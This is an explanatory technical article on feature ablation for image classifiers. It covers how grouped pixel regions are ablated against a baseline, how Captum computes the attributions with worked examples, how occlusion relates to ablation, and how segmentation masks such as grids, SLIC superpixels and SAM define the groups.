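# Feature ablation by groups: measuring what image segments contribute to a classifier's output

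## What is feature ablation, and why are pixels grouped?

Feature ablation explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by replacing part of the input with a neutral value, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. In images, the replaced part is usually a whole region, such as a bottle, a dog's face or a stretch of sky. If the score for "dog" drops sharply when a grey patch covers the face, the face contributed to that score. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on classifiers of any internal design.

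### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one score for each class on a fixed list. The list usually comes from ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 object categories. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) distinguishes image classification from semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel.

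The model's input is an array of numbers, with three for each pixel of a colour photograph: red, green and blue. A common input size is 224 × 224 pixels, which makes 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers. The network passes these through its layers, and the last layer gives one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

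An explanation has to be about one number, the target, which is usually the logit or the probability of one class. The choice matters because softmax makes the probability of each class depend on the logits of all the classes. If the third logit in the example rises from 0 to 2, the probability of the first class falls from 0.67 to 0.42, although its own logit has not changed. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, saw this effect in a photograph of an elephant for which the top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The explanations of the three logits looked alike, since much the same features identify every kind, but the explanations of the probabilities differed and showed that the ears separate one kind from the others. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the logit as the target when a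 model has many classes.

The target can be a class other than the one the model predicts. *Feature Ablation to Inspect ResNet Decisions*, a tutorial for Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods, computes what each region of a photograph contributes to the predicted class, "wine bottle", and to another class, "monitor". The target can also be a number. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) uses a model's estimate, from an ultrasound clip, of the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat.

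### Ablation, baseline, attribution, feature group

Feature ablation is like switching off breakers in a fuse box to find out where a house's power goes. Suppose the house draws 3 kilowatts. The owner switches off one breaker, reads the meter, switches the breaker back on and moves to the next. With the kitchen off, the meter falls to 1.2 kilowatts, so the kitchen accounts for 1.8. The meter reading corresponds to the target, switching off a breaker is the ablation, and the drop of 1.8 is the kitchen's attribution. All the appliances behind one breaker go off together, so they form a feature group and share one attribution. If a breaker connects solar panels on the roof, switching it off makes the meter rise, so the panels get a negative attribution.

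The comparison fails in two ways. The owner can add up the kilowatts drawn by each circuit to get the total, but the effects of image regions on a neural network generally do not add up. A pixel also has no "off" position like a breaker's, because any value in the array is some colour, even if that colour is black. Somebody therefore has to choose a baseline, the value that replaces the missing part. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) list black images, white images and the average of the two as common baselines for classifiers in *Captum*, the paper that presents the library, and leave the choice to the user.

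In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) trace the logic of feature ablation to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in everything but one circumstance. They count 26 explanation methods that rest on removing parts of the input. These methods differ in how they remove a part, which output they measure and how they summarise the results. Feature ablation makes the simplest choice in each case. It replaces one part at a time with a baseline, leaves the rest in place and measures the effect on one target output.

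### Why single pixels make poor units

The definition of feature ablation does not require groups. Captum's *Feature Ablation* explains that the library's routine treats each number in the input as a separate feature by default. A pixel's red and green values would then get separate attributions, and a 224 × 224 color photograph would yield 150,528 attributions.

Removing a single pixel usually changes the classifier's output very little, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. A dog's face with one grey dot on it is as recognisable as before. Zintgraf and colleagues expected removing one pixel to have no effect, and were surprised that they could measure one. But the signs of the single-pixel scores didn't show clearly which parts of the image counted for the class and which against it. Removing larger windows of pixels gave readable maps, though very large windows made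 the maps blurry. On ImageNet photographs, a window of 10 × 10 pixels struck a good balance.

Pixels also act jointly, and when they do, no list of single-pixel scores can be right. For example, suppose an output equals 1 when two particular pixels are both present and 0 otherwise. Adding either pixel alone to an empty image changes nothing, so each should score 0. Adding both raises the output by 1, so their scores should sum to 1. No two scores a and b satisfy all three conditions, and the total error, |a| + |b| + |1 − a − b|, is always at least 1. Ablation, which starts with both pixels present, has a similar problem. Removing either pixel lowers the output by 1, but so does removing both, so the single-pixel attributions add up to twice the actual drop. Treating the two pixels as one group with a score of 1 removes the error.

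You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, proved a general result of this kind for self-attributing networks, whose output is by construction a sum of contributions from parts of the input. For functions made of two products of features, with some features occurring in both, they derived a lower bound on the error of any network that gives each feature its own contribution. The error bounds they computed grew exponentially with the number of features. A network that assigns contributions to groups of features can reach zero error with as many groups as the function has terms. The groups must be the right ones, because groups that cut across the terms bring the error back. The theorem does not directly cover the ablation of ordinary classifiers.

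Grouping pixels also makes an explanation easier to understand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, observed that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, users can't be expected to understand it, even if they can see every weight. People describe pictures in terms of objects and areas. A common substitute for these is the superpixel, a small connected patch of similar colour that an algorithm finds without any knowledge of objects. According to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), superpixels reduce the number of units from thousands of pixels to a few hundred while keeping the important object boundaries. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) looks for a part of the image that is enough to reproduce the prediction, and it uses superpixels because selecting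 individual pixels can produce scattered fragments.

Grouping pixels also saves computing time. Ablation runs the model once per feature, plus once for the intact image. The photograph above takes 150,529 runs without grouping, and 13 if it is divided into twelve regions.

Grouping pixels loses detail, because all the pixels in a group receive the same score regardless of which ones affected the output. Some behaviour also can't be explained in terms of regions. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The model responds to the tint of the whole picture, which a list of present and absent superpixels can't express.

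### Where the method came from

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed in 2008 to explain a prediction by leaving out one attribute at a time and comparing the new prediction with the original. According to Zintgraf and colleagues, the pair identified three ways to leave an attribute out. The first is to mark it as unknown, which few classifiers allow. The second is to retrain the classifier without it, which is infeasible for a deep network and thousands of pixels. The third is to average the predictions over the values the attribute might have taken.

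Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a simpler substitute, a grey square. They wanted to know whether their network located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings, so they moved the square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped steeply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball in view, the top class became "tennis ball". This technique is now called occlusion. The square removes many pixels at once, but it follows a grid rather than the outlines of what is in the scene.

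In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced regions that follow the image with their method LIME. LIME divides the picture into superpixels, greys out random selections of them, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs and uses the linear model's weights as the scores. It therefore removes several regions at once, whereas feature ablation removes one at a time. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) still describes LIME for images as segmentation, perturbation and a local regression, which it applies to classifiers of document images. Zintgraf and colleagues extended the 2008 method from single features to square patches. Their more careful way of filling the patches was slow, taking 20 to 70 minutes per image on average, depending on the network.

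Captum, which Facebook AI developed for PyTorch models, makes grouping an option in a general ablation routine. Its first release consisted mainly of gradient-based methods, and version 0.2.0, released in March 2020, added feature ablation and occlusion. The user can supply a feature mask, an array of integers in which equal integers mark members of the same group. In the documentation's example, a mask divides a 4 × 4 input into four squares of four values each, so the routine performs four ablations instead of sixteen. Groups can also follow the outline of an object such as a bottle, and the routine handles text and tables as well as images.

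### Other meanings of "ablation"

In most machine-learning papers, an "ablation study" means removing a component of the model or a step of the training recipe, often training again, and comparing performance on a test set. Feature ablation leaves the trained model as it is, changes only the input, and measures the effect on one prediction. Zeiler and Fergus did both in one paper. Besides sliding the grey square, they removed layers from their network to measure how much each contributed to its accuracy.

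Ablation can also take place inside a trained network. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* lists a variant that replaces the values in a chosen layer instead of those in the image. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses both kinds. It blurs the image regions where an internal feature of the model is most active, to test whether those regions matter to the classifier. It also separately suppresses that feature within the network to test whether the feature itself matters.

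The term "feature ablation" is ambiguous. Covert and colleagues use it for LOCO ("leave one covariate out"), which trains a second model without the feature and compares the two models' errors over a whole dataset. This measures how useful the feature is in general, but an existing model can rely heavily on a feature for a given image even if a model trained without it would do just as well overall.

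### The main alternative: gradients

Gradient-based methods address the same question without removing anything. The gradient of the target is a list of slopes, one per input value, each giving the rate at which the target would change if that value rose by a tiny amount. Covert and colleagues describe these methods as using infinitesimal perturbations, where ablation makes a large one. A single backward pass through the network yields all 150,528 slopes, so pixels don't need to be grouped to save time, but the pass requires access to the network's internals. Saliency, the simplest method, uses the slopes as they are. Integrated Gradients averages them along a path from a baseline to the image, and Grad-CAM combines gradients with the activations of a convolutional layer into a coarse heatmap. Which approach is faster depends on the settings. In a test by Kokhlikyan and colleagues on one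 image and one graphics processor, Integrated Gradients with 2,990 steps took 41.6 seconds and feature ablation took 140.4. On eight processors, they took 15.1 and 22.0 seconds. The choice of method also affects the answer. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical ranking.

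## How is a group's attribution computed?

A short formula gives the attribution of a feature group:

A_G = f(x) − f(x with group G set to the baseline)

Here x is the array of input values, G is the group, and f is the function that turns the array into the target, such as the logit for "dog". Suppose that logit is 9.1 for an intact photograph and 6.4 when grey covers the dog's face. The attribution of the face is then 9.1 − 6.4 = 2.7. A positive attribution means the group raised the target, and a negative one means the group lowered it. Zero means this particular replacement did not change the target.

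The signs reverse if f measures an error instead of a score. Captum's related method, feature permutation, shuffles a group's values among the images in a batch instead of replacing them with a baseline. The example in its documentation subtracts the error after shuffling from the original error, so a useful feature gets a negative number because shuffling it increases the error.

An attribution has the same unit as its target. If the target is a probability, an attribution of 0.3 means that removing the group lowers the probability by 30 percentage points. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies the formula to language models, with words or phrases as the features and the log-probability of a chosen text as the target. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so with natural logarithms an attribution of 0.69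 means that removing the phrase halves the probability of the text.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, describe removal-based methods by two choices: how to remove features, and how to combine the model's outputs on the resulting partial inputs into scores. An image with four groups has 2⁴ = 16 versions, from the intact image to one with every group removed. Ablation uses the model's outputs on only five of them, the intact image and the four that each lack one group. The Shapley value, which is a group's average effect over all orders in which the groups could be added, uses all sixteen.

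Because the formula contains only outputs, two models that return the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if their internal designs differ. Lin and colleagues point out that some other attribution methods lack this property. They also prove a limit on how much an attribution can change when the image changes slightly. If moving the input by a distance d never changes the model's output by more than L × d, the same is true after a fixed baseline replaces some of the features. An attribution is the difference between two such outputs, so it can change by at most 2 × L × d. This limit assumes that the feature mask stays the same, so it no longer applies if an algorithm segments the altered image again and draws different regions.

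### The procedure in Captum

Captum's source code follows the formula closely. The user supplies the image, the target and a feature mask, and can also supply a baseline, which is otherwise zero. The routine then works through these steps:

1. Run the model on the intact image and store the value of the target.
2. Create an array of zeros in the shape of the input, to hold the attributions.
3. Take one integer from the feature mask and build a binary mask m, which is 1 wherever the feature mask holds that integer and 0 everywhere else.
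4. Blend the image x with the baseline b by computing x × (1 − m) + b × m. Where m is 0 the image keeps its value, and where m is 1 the baseline takes over.
5. Run the model on the blended image.
6. Subtract the new value of the target from the stored one.
7. Multiply the difference by m and add the result to the array from step 2. This writes the difference to every member of the group and leaves the other positions alone.
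8. Return to step 3 with the next integer, starting again from the intact image.

Step 8 returns to the intact image so that all the other groups stay in place during each ablation. If the routine left earlier groups blank, later attributions would depend on the order of the integers, which are only labels.

A feature mask can have fewer channels than the image. For a colour photograph, a single channel of integers is enough. PyTorch applies it to the red, green and blue values, so all three are ablated together. To measure what a region's red values contribute, a user can supply a three-channel mask whose red channel uses different integers from the other two.

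### A worked example

Captum's documentation uses a 4 × 4 input divided into four 2 × 2 squares. Suppose every pixel equals 1, the baseline is 0, and the model is a weighted sum of the pixels in which all pixels in a square have the same weight. If the weights for the four squares are 0.5, −0.25, 0 and 0.1, the score for the intact input is 4 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 + 4 × 0 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4.

| Group | Position | Weight per pixel | Score without the group | Attribution |
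|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | top left | 0.5 | −0.6 | 2.0 |
| 1 | top right | −0.25 | 2.4 | −1.0 |
| 2 | bottom left | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | bottom right | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Removing the top-left square lowers the score from 1.4 to −0.6, so its attribution is 2.0. Removing only the top-right square raises the score from 1.4 to 2.4, so its attribution is −1.0. The model doesn't use the bottom-left square, so its attribution is 0. The bottom-right square's attribution is 0.4.

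The four attributions add up to 1.4, the score of the intact image. For a linear model, the attributions always add up to f(x) − f(b), the score of the image minus the score of the baseline. Sarpong and Commey call this property completeness. It holds because f(x) is a constant plus the sum of w_i × x_i over all pixels, so ablating a group removes w_i × (x_i − b_i) for each pixel i in it and changes nothing else. In the example f(b) is 0, so the sum equals the score. If the model also added a constant of 3, the score would be 4.4 and the attributions would still sum to 1.4, because ablation doesn't change the constant.

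Completeness also holds for a model that is non-linear within each group, as long as its output is a sum of separate terms, one per group. Image classifiers do not have this structure, so completeness generally fails for them.

### Why the attribution map has the wrong sum

The routine returns an array of the same shape as the input, with each group's attribution copied to all its pixels. For the example, the array is:

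```
2.0   2.0  −1.0  −1.0
2.0   2.0  −1.0  −1.0
0     0     0.4   0.4
0     0     0.4   0.4
```

Summing this map gives 8 − 4 + 0 + 1.6 = 5.6, four times the correct total, because each group has four pixels and each pixel holds the value for the whole group. The 2.0 in the corner is the whole group's contribution, and ablating that pixel alone would lower the score by 0.5. In a colour photograph, the red, green and blue values each hold a copy as well, so the sum counts every pixel three times. If the groups differ in size, the error is not a constant factor, because the value for a region of 10,000 pixels is counted 10,000 times and the value for a region of 50 pixels is counted 50 times.

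The remedy is to read one value from each group and discard the copies. Captum makes this easier in ImageMaskInput, a component for vision-language models, which take an image and text and reply in text. One of its functions returns a single score per segment, and another maps the scores onto the pixels for display.

ImageMaskInput also accepts a list of separate masks, which may overlap or leave gaps. In the display, a pixel that belongs to two segments gets the sum of their scores. Suppose the car in a photograph has an attribution of 2.0 and its wheel, which is also a separate segment, has 0.5. The wheel's pixels then show 2.5, even though ablating the car already removed the wheel. Pixels outside every mask show 0, the same as a segment that made no difference, although those pixels were never tested.

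### Should the scores be divided by area?

Captum's routine does not adjust for group size, so a large region can score higher than a small one just because it has more pixels. If a user splits the top-left square of the example into one pixel and a group of three, the single pixel gets 0.5 and the group gets 1.5, although the model gives all four pixels the same weight. Dividing each attribution by the number of pixels in its group gives 0.5 for both.

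Division also corrects the sum. The map of the original example becomes 0.5, −0.25, 0 and 0.1 per pixel, which adds up to 1.4 across all pixels, the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. These per-pixel values equal the model's weights because the model is linear and every pixel differs from the baseline by exactly 1.

In other models, dividing a group's attribution by its area can be misleading, because the quotient is an average over the group and need not match the effect of ablating any part of it. In the earlier example, the output is 1 only when two particular pixels are both present. Together the two pixels have an attribution of 1, or 0.5 per pixel, but removing either one alone lowers the output by 1. Even in the linear example, merging the two top squares gives a group with an attribution of 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, or 0.125 per pixel, while the pixels in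 it have weights of 0.5 and −0.25.

Dividing attribution by pixel count can also exaggerate the importance of small regions. If a sky of 20,000 pixels has an attribution of 2.0 and a stray sliver of 20 pixels has 0.01, the sliver scores five times as high per pixel, although removing it hardly changes the model's output. If a segmentation had many such slivers, they would appear at the top of the ranking.

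The undivided attribution measures the effect of removing the whole dog, so it suits questions about how much the prediction depends on the dog as a whole. The attribution divided by area suits questions about where evidence is concentrated, or which regions lower the score most per pixel removed. It is safest to report the undivided attribution and the area together, because readers can then do the division themselves, whereas a map of only the quotients leaves out the measured effects.

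### What the computation costs

With K groups, the method needs K + 1 evaluations of the image. The model runs only forwards, and Captum switches off gradient tracking, so PyTorch does not have to keep the intermediate results a backward pass would need. The function under study does not have to be differentiable, or even a neural network, since the routine also accepts functions that return an ordinary number.

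The perturbations_per_eval setting controls how many ablated copies of the image can go into one batch. If its value is p, the number of calls to the model is K/p, rounded up, plus one. For 12 regions, raising p from the default of 1 to 5 cuts the calls from 13 to 4: one for the intact image, two with five ablated copies each and one with the remaining two. The model still processes 13 images, so the gain comes from using the hardware more fully. Larger batches also use more memory. If several graphics processors share the work, each processes part of the batch.

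Batching requires a function that returns a separate output for each image. A function that returns one number for the whole batch, such as an average loss, would mix the effects of different ablations, so p has to stay at 1 for such functions. Captum compares the shape of the output with the size of the batch and stops with an error if the two do not match.

The routine can also explain several photographs in one call, each with its own segmentation. It ablates region 0 in all of them, then region 1, and so on. Once a photograph has no regions left to ablate, it passes through unchanged while the others continue.

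The number of groups matters more as models grow. A Captum tutorial from 2026 applies the method to Gemma-4-31B, a vision-language model from Google, using a photograph of a Volkswagen Beetle in front of a yellow wall. The model first describes the picture in one sentence. The routine then covers one segment at a time and measures how the log-probability of that sentence changes. The segments come either from SAM-2, a segmentation model, which finds 14, or from a grid of 20 cells. The run with 14 segments can take a few minutes. The tutorial describes the grid as faster, but it requires six more ablations, so any time saved must come from not running SAM-2.

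One set of ablations can produce attributions for many targets. In the tutorial, it gives each segment a separate attribution for each word or word fragment of the sentence, so a user can see which segments mattered for "Volkswagen Beetle" and which for the wooden doors. A segment's attributions for these pieces add up to its attribution for the whole sentence, because Miglani and colleagues define the log-probability of a text as the sum of the log-probabilities of its pieces. This reasoning does not justify adding attributions across segments.

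### Occlusion as a special case

Captum defines occlusion as a subclass of feature ablation. Occlusion builds its binary masks from the position of a sliding rectangular window instead of reading them from a feature mask, but uses the same code for blending, running the model and subtracting.

Windows, however, can overlap, so one pixel may belong to several groups. The routine adds up the differences for each pixel and divides by the number of windows that covered it. Captum's documentation accordingly describes a pixel's attribution as the average over the windows that contain it. Because the routine doesn't divide by the windows' area, each pixel's attribution still reflects the effect of whole windows.

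A 3 × 3 window on the 4 × 4 example shows what the averaging does. Moving one pixel at a time, the window fits in four positions. Covering the top left lowers the score by 1.6, the top right by 0.2, the bottom left by 0.95 and the bottom right by 0.4. Averaging gives this map, rounded to two decimals:

```
1.60   0.90   0.90   0.20
1.28   0.79   0.79   0.30
1.28   0.79   0.79   0.30
0.95   0.68   0.68   0.40
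```

Every value is positive, although four pixels have negative weights. The third pixel in the top row has a weight of −0.25 but gets 0.90, because both windows that cover it also cover pixels with positive weights. The bottom-left corner has a weight of zero but gets 0.95. Group ablation with the right mask identified both the negative square and the irrelevant one. The window is very large for such a small image, but the same blending of neighbours happens on a smaller scale in photographs, wherever a window straddles the edge of an object.

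Occlusion also tends to need many more runs. A 10 × 10 window that moves one pixel at a time, the default step, has 215 × 215 = 46,225 positions on a 224 × 224 image. Moving it ten pixels at a time reduces this to 23 × 23 = 529, with the windows at the far edges cut off by the image border. Captum rejects steps larger than the window, which would leave gaps. When the step equals the window size, the windows don't overlap, and occlusion becomes group ablation with a grid as the feature mask. A 2 × 2 window with a step of 2 exactly reproduces the four attributions in the worked example.

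### Groups that span several inputs

Some models take more than one array, for example a colour photograph and an infrared image of the same scene. Each array, or tensor in PyTorch's terminology, has its own feature mask. According to Captum's earlier documentation, the routine ablated each tensor's features independently. If the dog was labelled 3 in both masks, the routine removed the dog first from the photograph and then, in a separate run, from the infrared image, and computed an attribution for each.

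In the current code, values marked with the same integer in two masks belong to one group. The routine finds every tensor whose mask contains that integer, sets the matching values in all of them to the baseline at once, runs the model once and assigns the same difference in output to every member of the group. This can give quite a different result from ablating each tensor separately. If two input images show the same dog and the model can recognise it from either one, removing the dog from one image at a time may barely change the score, while removing it from both produces the full drop.

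The change also affects users who did not intend to link their inputs. If two masks each number their regions from 0, region 0 of the photograph and region 0 of the infrared image are now treated as one group, even if one is the sky and the other is the dog. To get separate attributions, users have to continue the first mask's numbering in the second.

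## How does a segmentation mask define the groups?

Each pixel of a feature mask holds an integer id that identifies its group. Segmentation masks already have this form, so Captum's ResNet tutorial uses a hand-drawn mask from a segmentation dataset as a feature mask with little change.

One layer of ids works for all three colours because of broadcasting, in which PyTorch stretches a dimension of size 1 to match the other array. For a photograph with H rows and W columns, the image has the shape 1 × 3 × H × W and the mask 1 × 1 × H × W. The first dimension counts the photographs, and PyTorch broadcasts it too, so if a user passes eight photographs and one mask, all eight get the same regions. This suits aligned pictures, such as frames from a fixed camera, but in unrelated photographs, region 2 might cover a dog in one and lawn in the next.

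The mask also has to match the image that the model receives, so if the user shrinks or crops the photograph, the mask needs the same change. Ordinary resizing averages neighbouring pixels, so between region 0 and region 20 it could create a strip of pixels with the id 10, which may belong to another region. Nearest-neighbour resizing avoids this by copying the id of the closest original pixel. Captum's ImageMaskInput stops with an error if the mask and the image differ in size.

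Without a mask, ImageMaskInput treats the whole image as a single group, the opposite of the general ablation routine's default.

### Do gaps in the numbering matter?

Captum's documentation specifies ids from 0 to K − 1 for K groups. Masks from datasets often skip some ids. PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn masks, uses 0 for the background, 1 to 20 for its object categories and 255 for pixels that belong to no class, such as object borders. The mask in the ResNet tutorial contains only the ids 0, 5, 20 and 255. According to the tutorial, Captum would treat it as 256 groups, most of them empty. The attributions would still be correct, but the method would need 257 runs instead of 5, and the 252 extra runs would all process an unchanged picture.

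That warning applies to older code. Earlier versions of Captum's feature permutation routine built a binary mask for every integer in a range, whether or not any pixel held it. The 2026 source code of Captum's ablation routine loops over the ids in a table that links each id to the input tensors containing it. An id that no pixel holds should have no entry in the table and require no run, so the four ids above should take five runs even with the gaps.

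Consecutive ids are still the safer choice. The documentation specifies them, and Captum's code for Shapley values still imports a function for finding the highest id, which suggests that gaps may slow down other methods that use the same mask.

Renumbering ids one at a time can merge two segments if a new id is already in use. The tutorial changes 5 to 1, then 20 to 2, then 255 to 3, which works because no pixel in that photograph already has the ids 1, 2 or 3. In PASCAL VOC, 1 means aeroplane and 5 means bottle, so in a picture with both, changing 5 to 1 would merge them into one group. It is safer to list the distinct ids and replace each with its position in the list, which ImageMaskInput does automatically.

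### Grids and superpixels

A regular grid needs no segmentation algorithm. Captum's Gemma 4 tutorial divides a 640 × 480 pixel photograph into 4 rows and 5 columns, so each cell is 128 pixels wide and 120 high. A cell's id is its row number times 5 plus its column number, counting both from 0. The cell in the third row and fourth column therefore has id 2 × 5 + 3 = 13. If the image doesn't divide evenly, the last row and column include the leftover pixels.

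Equal cells avoid comparing large regions with small ones, and a user can lay the same grid over many photographs. But cell borders cut across objects. A cell that holds half a dog's ear and a patch of sofa gets one attribution, so you can't tell whether the ear or the sofa produced it. Shifting the grid by half a cell could change the ranking.

Superpixels follow the edges in the picture. A common algorithm for finding them is SLIC, short for Simple Linear Iterative Clustering. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based*, describe it as a loop that assigns pixels to the closest centre and then recalculates the centres. In more detail, it works like this:

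1. Choose the number of segments and place that many centres at an even spacing S. With 49 centres on a 224 × 224 image, S is 32 pixels.
2. Describe every pixel and every centre by five numbers, three for colour and two for position.
3. Assign each pixel to the centre with the smallest distance D, where D² = c² + (m/S)² × p². Here c is the difference in colour, p is the distance in pixels, and m is a setting called compactness.
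4. Move each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the centres barely move.
6. Join stray fragments to a neighbouring segment.

The compactness m controls how closely a segment's shape can follow colour. Suppose a pixel lies 16 pixels from centre A, with a colour difference of 12, and 24 pixels from centre B, with a colour difference of 3. With S = 32 and m = 10, D is 13.0 for A and 8.1 for B, so the pixel joins B, which is closer in colour. With m = 40, D is 23.3 for A and 30.1 for B, so the pixel joins A, which is closer in position. High values of m give almost square segments, much like a grid.

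SLIC uses only colour and position, so it may group a white dog with the snow behind it and may split a spotted dog into a dozen segments. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, note that conventional algorithms often divide one object into several superpixels and blur the distinction between objects.

### Masks that follow objects

A class mask gives all pixels of one category the same id. In the bottle photograph from the ResNet tutorial, for example, three bottles form one group. The group's attribution measures the effect of removing all three at once, so it can't show whether one bottle in the foreground accounts for the whole effect, or whether one of the three lowers the score.

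A mask's categories come from its dataset and may not match the classifier's. A computer keyboard is an ImageNet class but not a PASCAL VOC category, so a PASCAL VOC class mask labels a keyboard on a desk as background, along with the desk and the wall. If the background gets a high attribution, a reader could wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the keyboard's surroundings.

An instance mask gives each object its own id, so every bottle gets its own attribution. But if one bottle is enough for the classifier, removing any single bottle may change the output little, and all three can score near zero. Comparing the instance scores with the score from the class mask reveals this, but requires one extra run for the merged group. Neither mask shows which part of a bottle matters, such as the neck or the label.

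Segment Anything models (SAM) outline objects and parts without assigning them to categories. The user can prompt SAM with a point, a box or, in some versions, text, or can let it segment everything in the image. Knab and colleagues segment everything, using a grid of 32 points per side, or 1,024 prompts per image. SAM outputs a list of binary masks, one per segment. Masks may overlap, because a car, its doors and its windscreen can each have one, and some pixels may not be in any mask.

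SAM's segments are usually easier to name than superpixels, but they come from a second neural network that makes its own errors. They also reflect what people regard as objects, while a classifier might respond to a texture that runs across the dog and the carpet, which no object mask would isolate. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that explanations users find intuitive may not match how the model works.

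### Coarse regions cancel and fine regions split

The size of the regions affects the attributions as much as their outlines do. A coarse region can contain parts that raise the target and parts that lower it. Suppose a dog contributes 3.0 to the logit for "dog" and a cat beside it contributes −2.5. If the effects add up, a single region containing both animals gets an attribution of 0.5. A reader would conclude that the animals hardly matter, although both have strong effects.

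A fine segmentation can hide evidence as well. Suppose the logit for "dog" is 6 when at least half of the dog's face is visible, and below that falls in proportion to the visible area, reaching 0 when the whole face is removed. As one group, the face has an attribution of 6. If the mask splits the face into two equal halves, each half gets 0, because the other half keeps the logit at 6. Ten equal strips also get 0 each. The attributions of the parts therefore don't determine the attribution of the whole, so scoring a merged region requires running the model again with that region removed.

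In *From Pixels to Perception*, Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) hid evenly spaced pixels, the smallest pieces that can be removed from an image, and measured a classifier's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, hiding 80% of the pixels lowered accuracy only from 95.8% to 94.6%. On ImageNet, hiding half of them lowered it from 71.2% to 70.7%. Scattered pixels are so redundant that removing most of them leaves the content intact. However, these classifiers had been trained on masked images. An ordinary classifier may do much worse on such images, so these figures don't predict how ablation would affect its output.

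Starting with large segments and then refining them avoids having to choose a single size. Knab and colleagues arrange SAM's segments in a tree, with a car above its doors and windows. Their method scores the large segments, splits the most important ones into their parts and scores again. The same approach would save time in plain ablation. With 14 objects of five parts each, ablating the objects and then the parts of the top three takes 30 runs, compared with 71 for ablating every part. But it would miss the dog and cat above if they shared a region, since a score of 0.5 might be too low for that region to be split.

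### Overlapping masks and unassigned pixels

Each pixel in an integer array holds only one id, so overlapping segments require ImageMaskInput's list of binary masks. If a user supplies both formats, Captum ignores the array.

Overlap inflates the sum of the segment scores as well as the pixel map, even for a linear model. In the earlier example, the car scores 2.0 and its wheel scores 0.5. Suppose the background scores 1.0. Removing everything lowers the target by 3.0, but the three scores sum to 3.5 because the car's score already includes the wheel's 0.5. Each score is still correct on its own, so it is better to read the scores individually than to add them up or read them off the map.

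Users can avoid overlap by converting the list to an integer array, but this changes the groups. If they paint the large masks first and the small ones on top, the wheel keeps its own id and the car's group loses the wheel's pixels. The car's attribution in the linear example is then 1.5 instead of 2.0. If they paint in the opposite order, the car covers the wheel, and the wheel's group disappears.

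ImageMaskInput never ablates pixels that no mask covers. A user can test them by adding one more mask that covers them all. That group may consist of scattered pieces of border and background, but its score shows whether the other masks leave out something important.

To clean up SAM's output, Knab and colleagues drop segments smaller than 500 pixels and then measure the overlap of each pair as the shared area divided by the area of one segment. For example, if a wheel of 3,000 pixels lies wholly inside a car of 40,000, the shared area is all of the wheel but only 7.5% of the car, so the wheel goes below the car in the tree. At the top level they keep only the large segments. Finally, they add each unassigned area to the closest segment. Every pixel then belongs to exactly one group, but some groups contain pixels unrelated to the object the group is named after.

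### Explaining a caption with 14 segments or 20 cells

In the Gemma 4 tutorial, the model describes the image as a light teal vintage Volkswagen Beetle in profile against a yellow wall with two brown wooden doors. Captum fills each removed segment with white by default, then preprocesses the altered image the same way as the original and uses the same prompt.

The reply has 21 tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model handles as units), including the full stop and an end-of-reply marker. Each segment gets one attribution per token, so the 14 segments from SAM-2 yield 14 × 21 = 294 attributions from 15 runs. The grid of 20 cells yields 420 attributions from 21 runs.

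SAM-2's segments follow the car's body, windows and wheels, so a user can test which part of the car supports the word "Beetle". A grid cell at the edge of the car, however, contains both teal paint and yellow wall. Covering it could lower the probability of both "teal" and "yellow", and the score for the whole sentence would combine the two effects. The tutorial calls the grid simpler but, for this reason, potentially harder to interpret.

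Token scores also need careful interpretation, because each token's probability depends on the preceding words as well as the image, and those words stay in place during the ablation. If the ablation removes the car, "Volkswagen" may become very unlikely, but "Beetle" may remain likely because it so often follows "Volkswagen". The car would then score low for "Beetle", although the phrase as a whole depends on the car. The sum of the token scores over the phrase is a better measure of the car's contribution.

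Segmentation can also affect the results for individual words. If each door has its own segment, covering one door leaves the other in view, so the word "wooden" may lose little support while "two" loses a lot. Covering a single segment that contains both doors would remove the evidence for both words.

### How much does the choice of segmentation matter?

Pihlgren and Främling compared a 7 × 7 grid with 49 SLIC segments. They explained the top prediction of the convolutional networks AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. The replacement was the average colour of ImageNet, which covered the centre of a segment almost completely and faded out towards the border. They tested more than 300 combinations of settings, which took close to a billion runs of the models.

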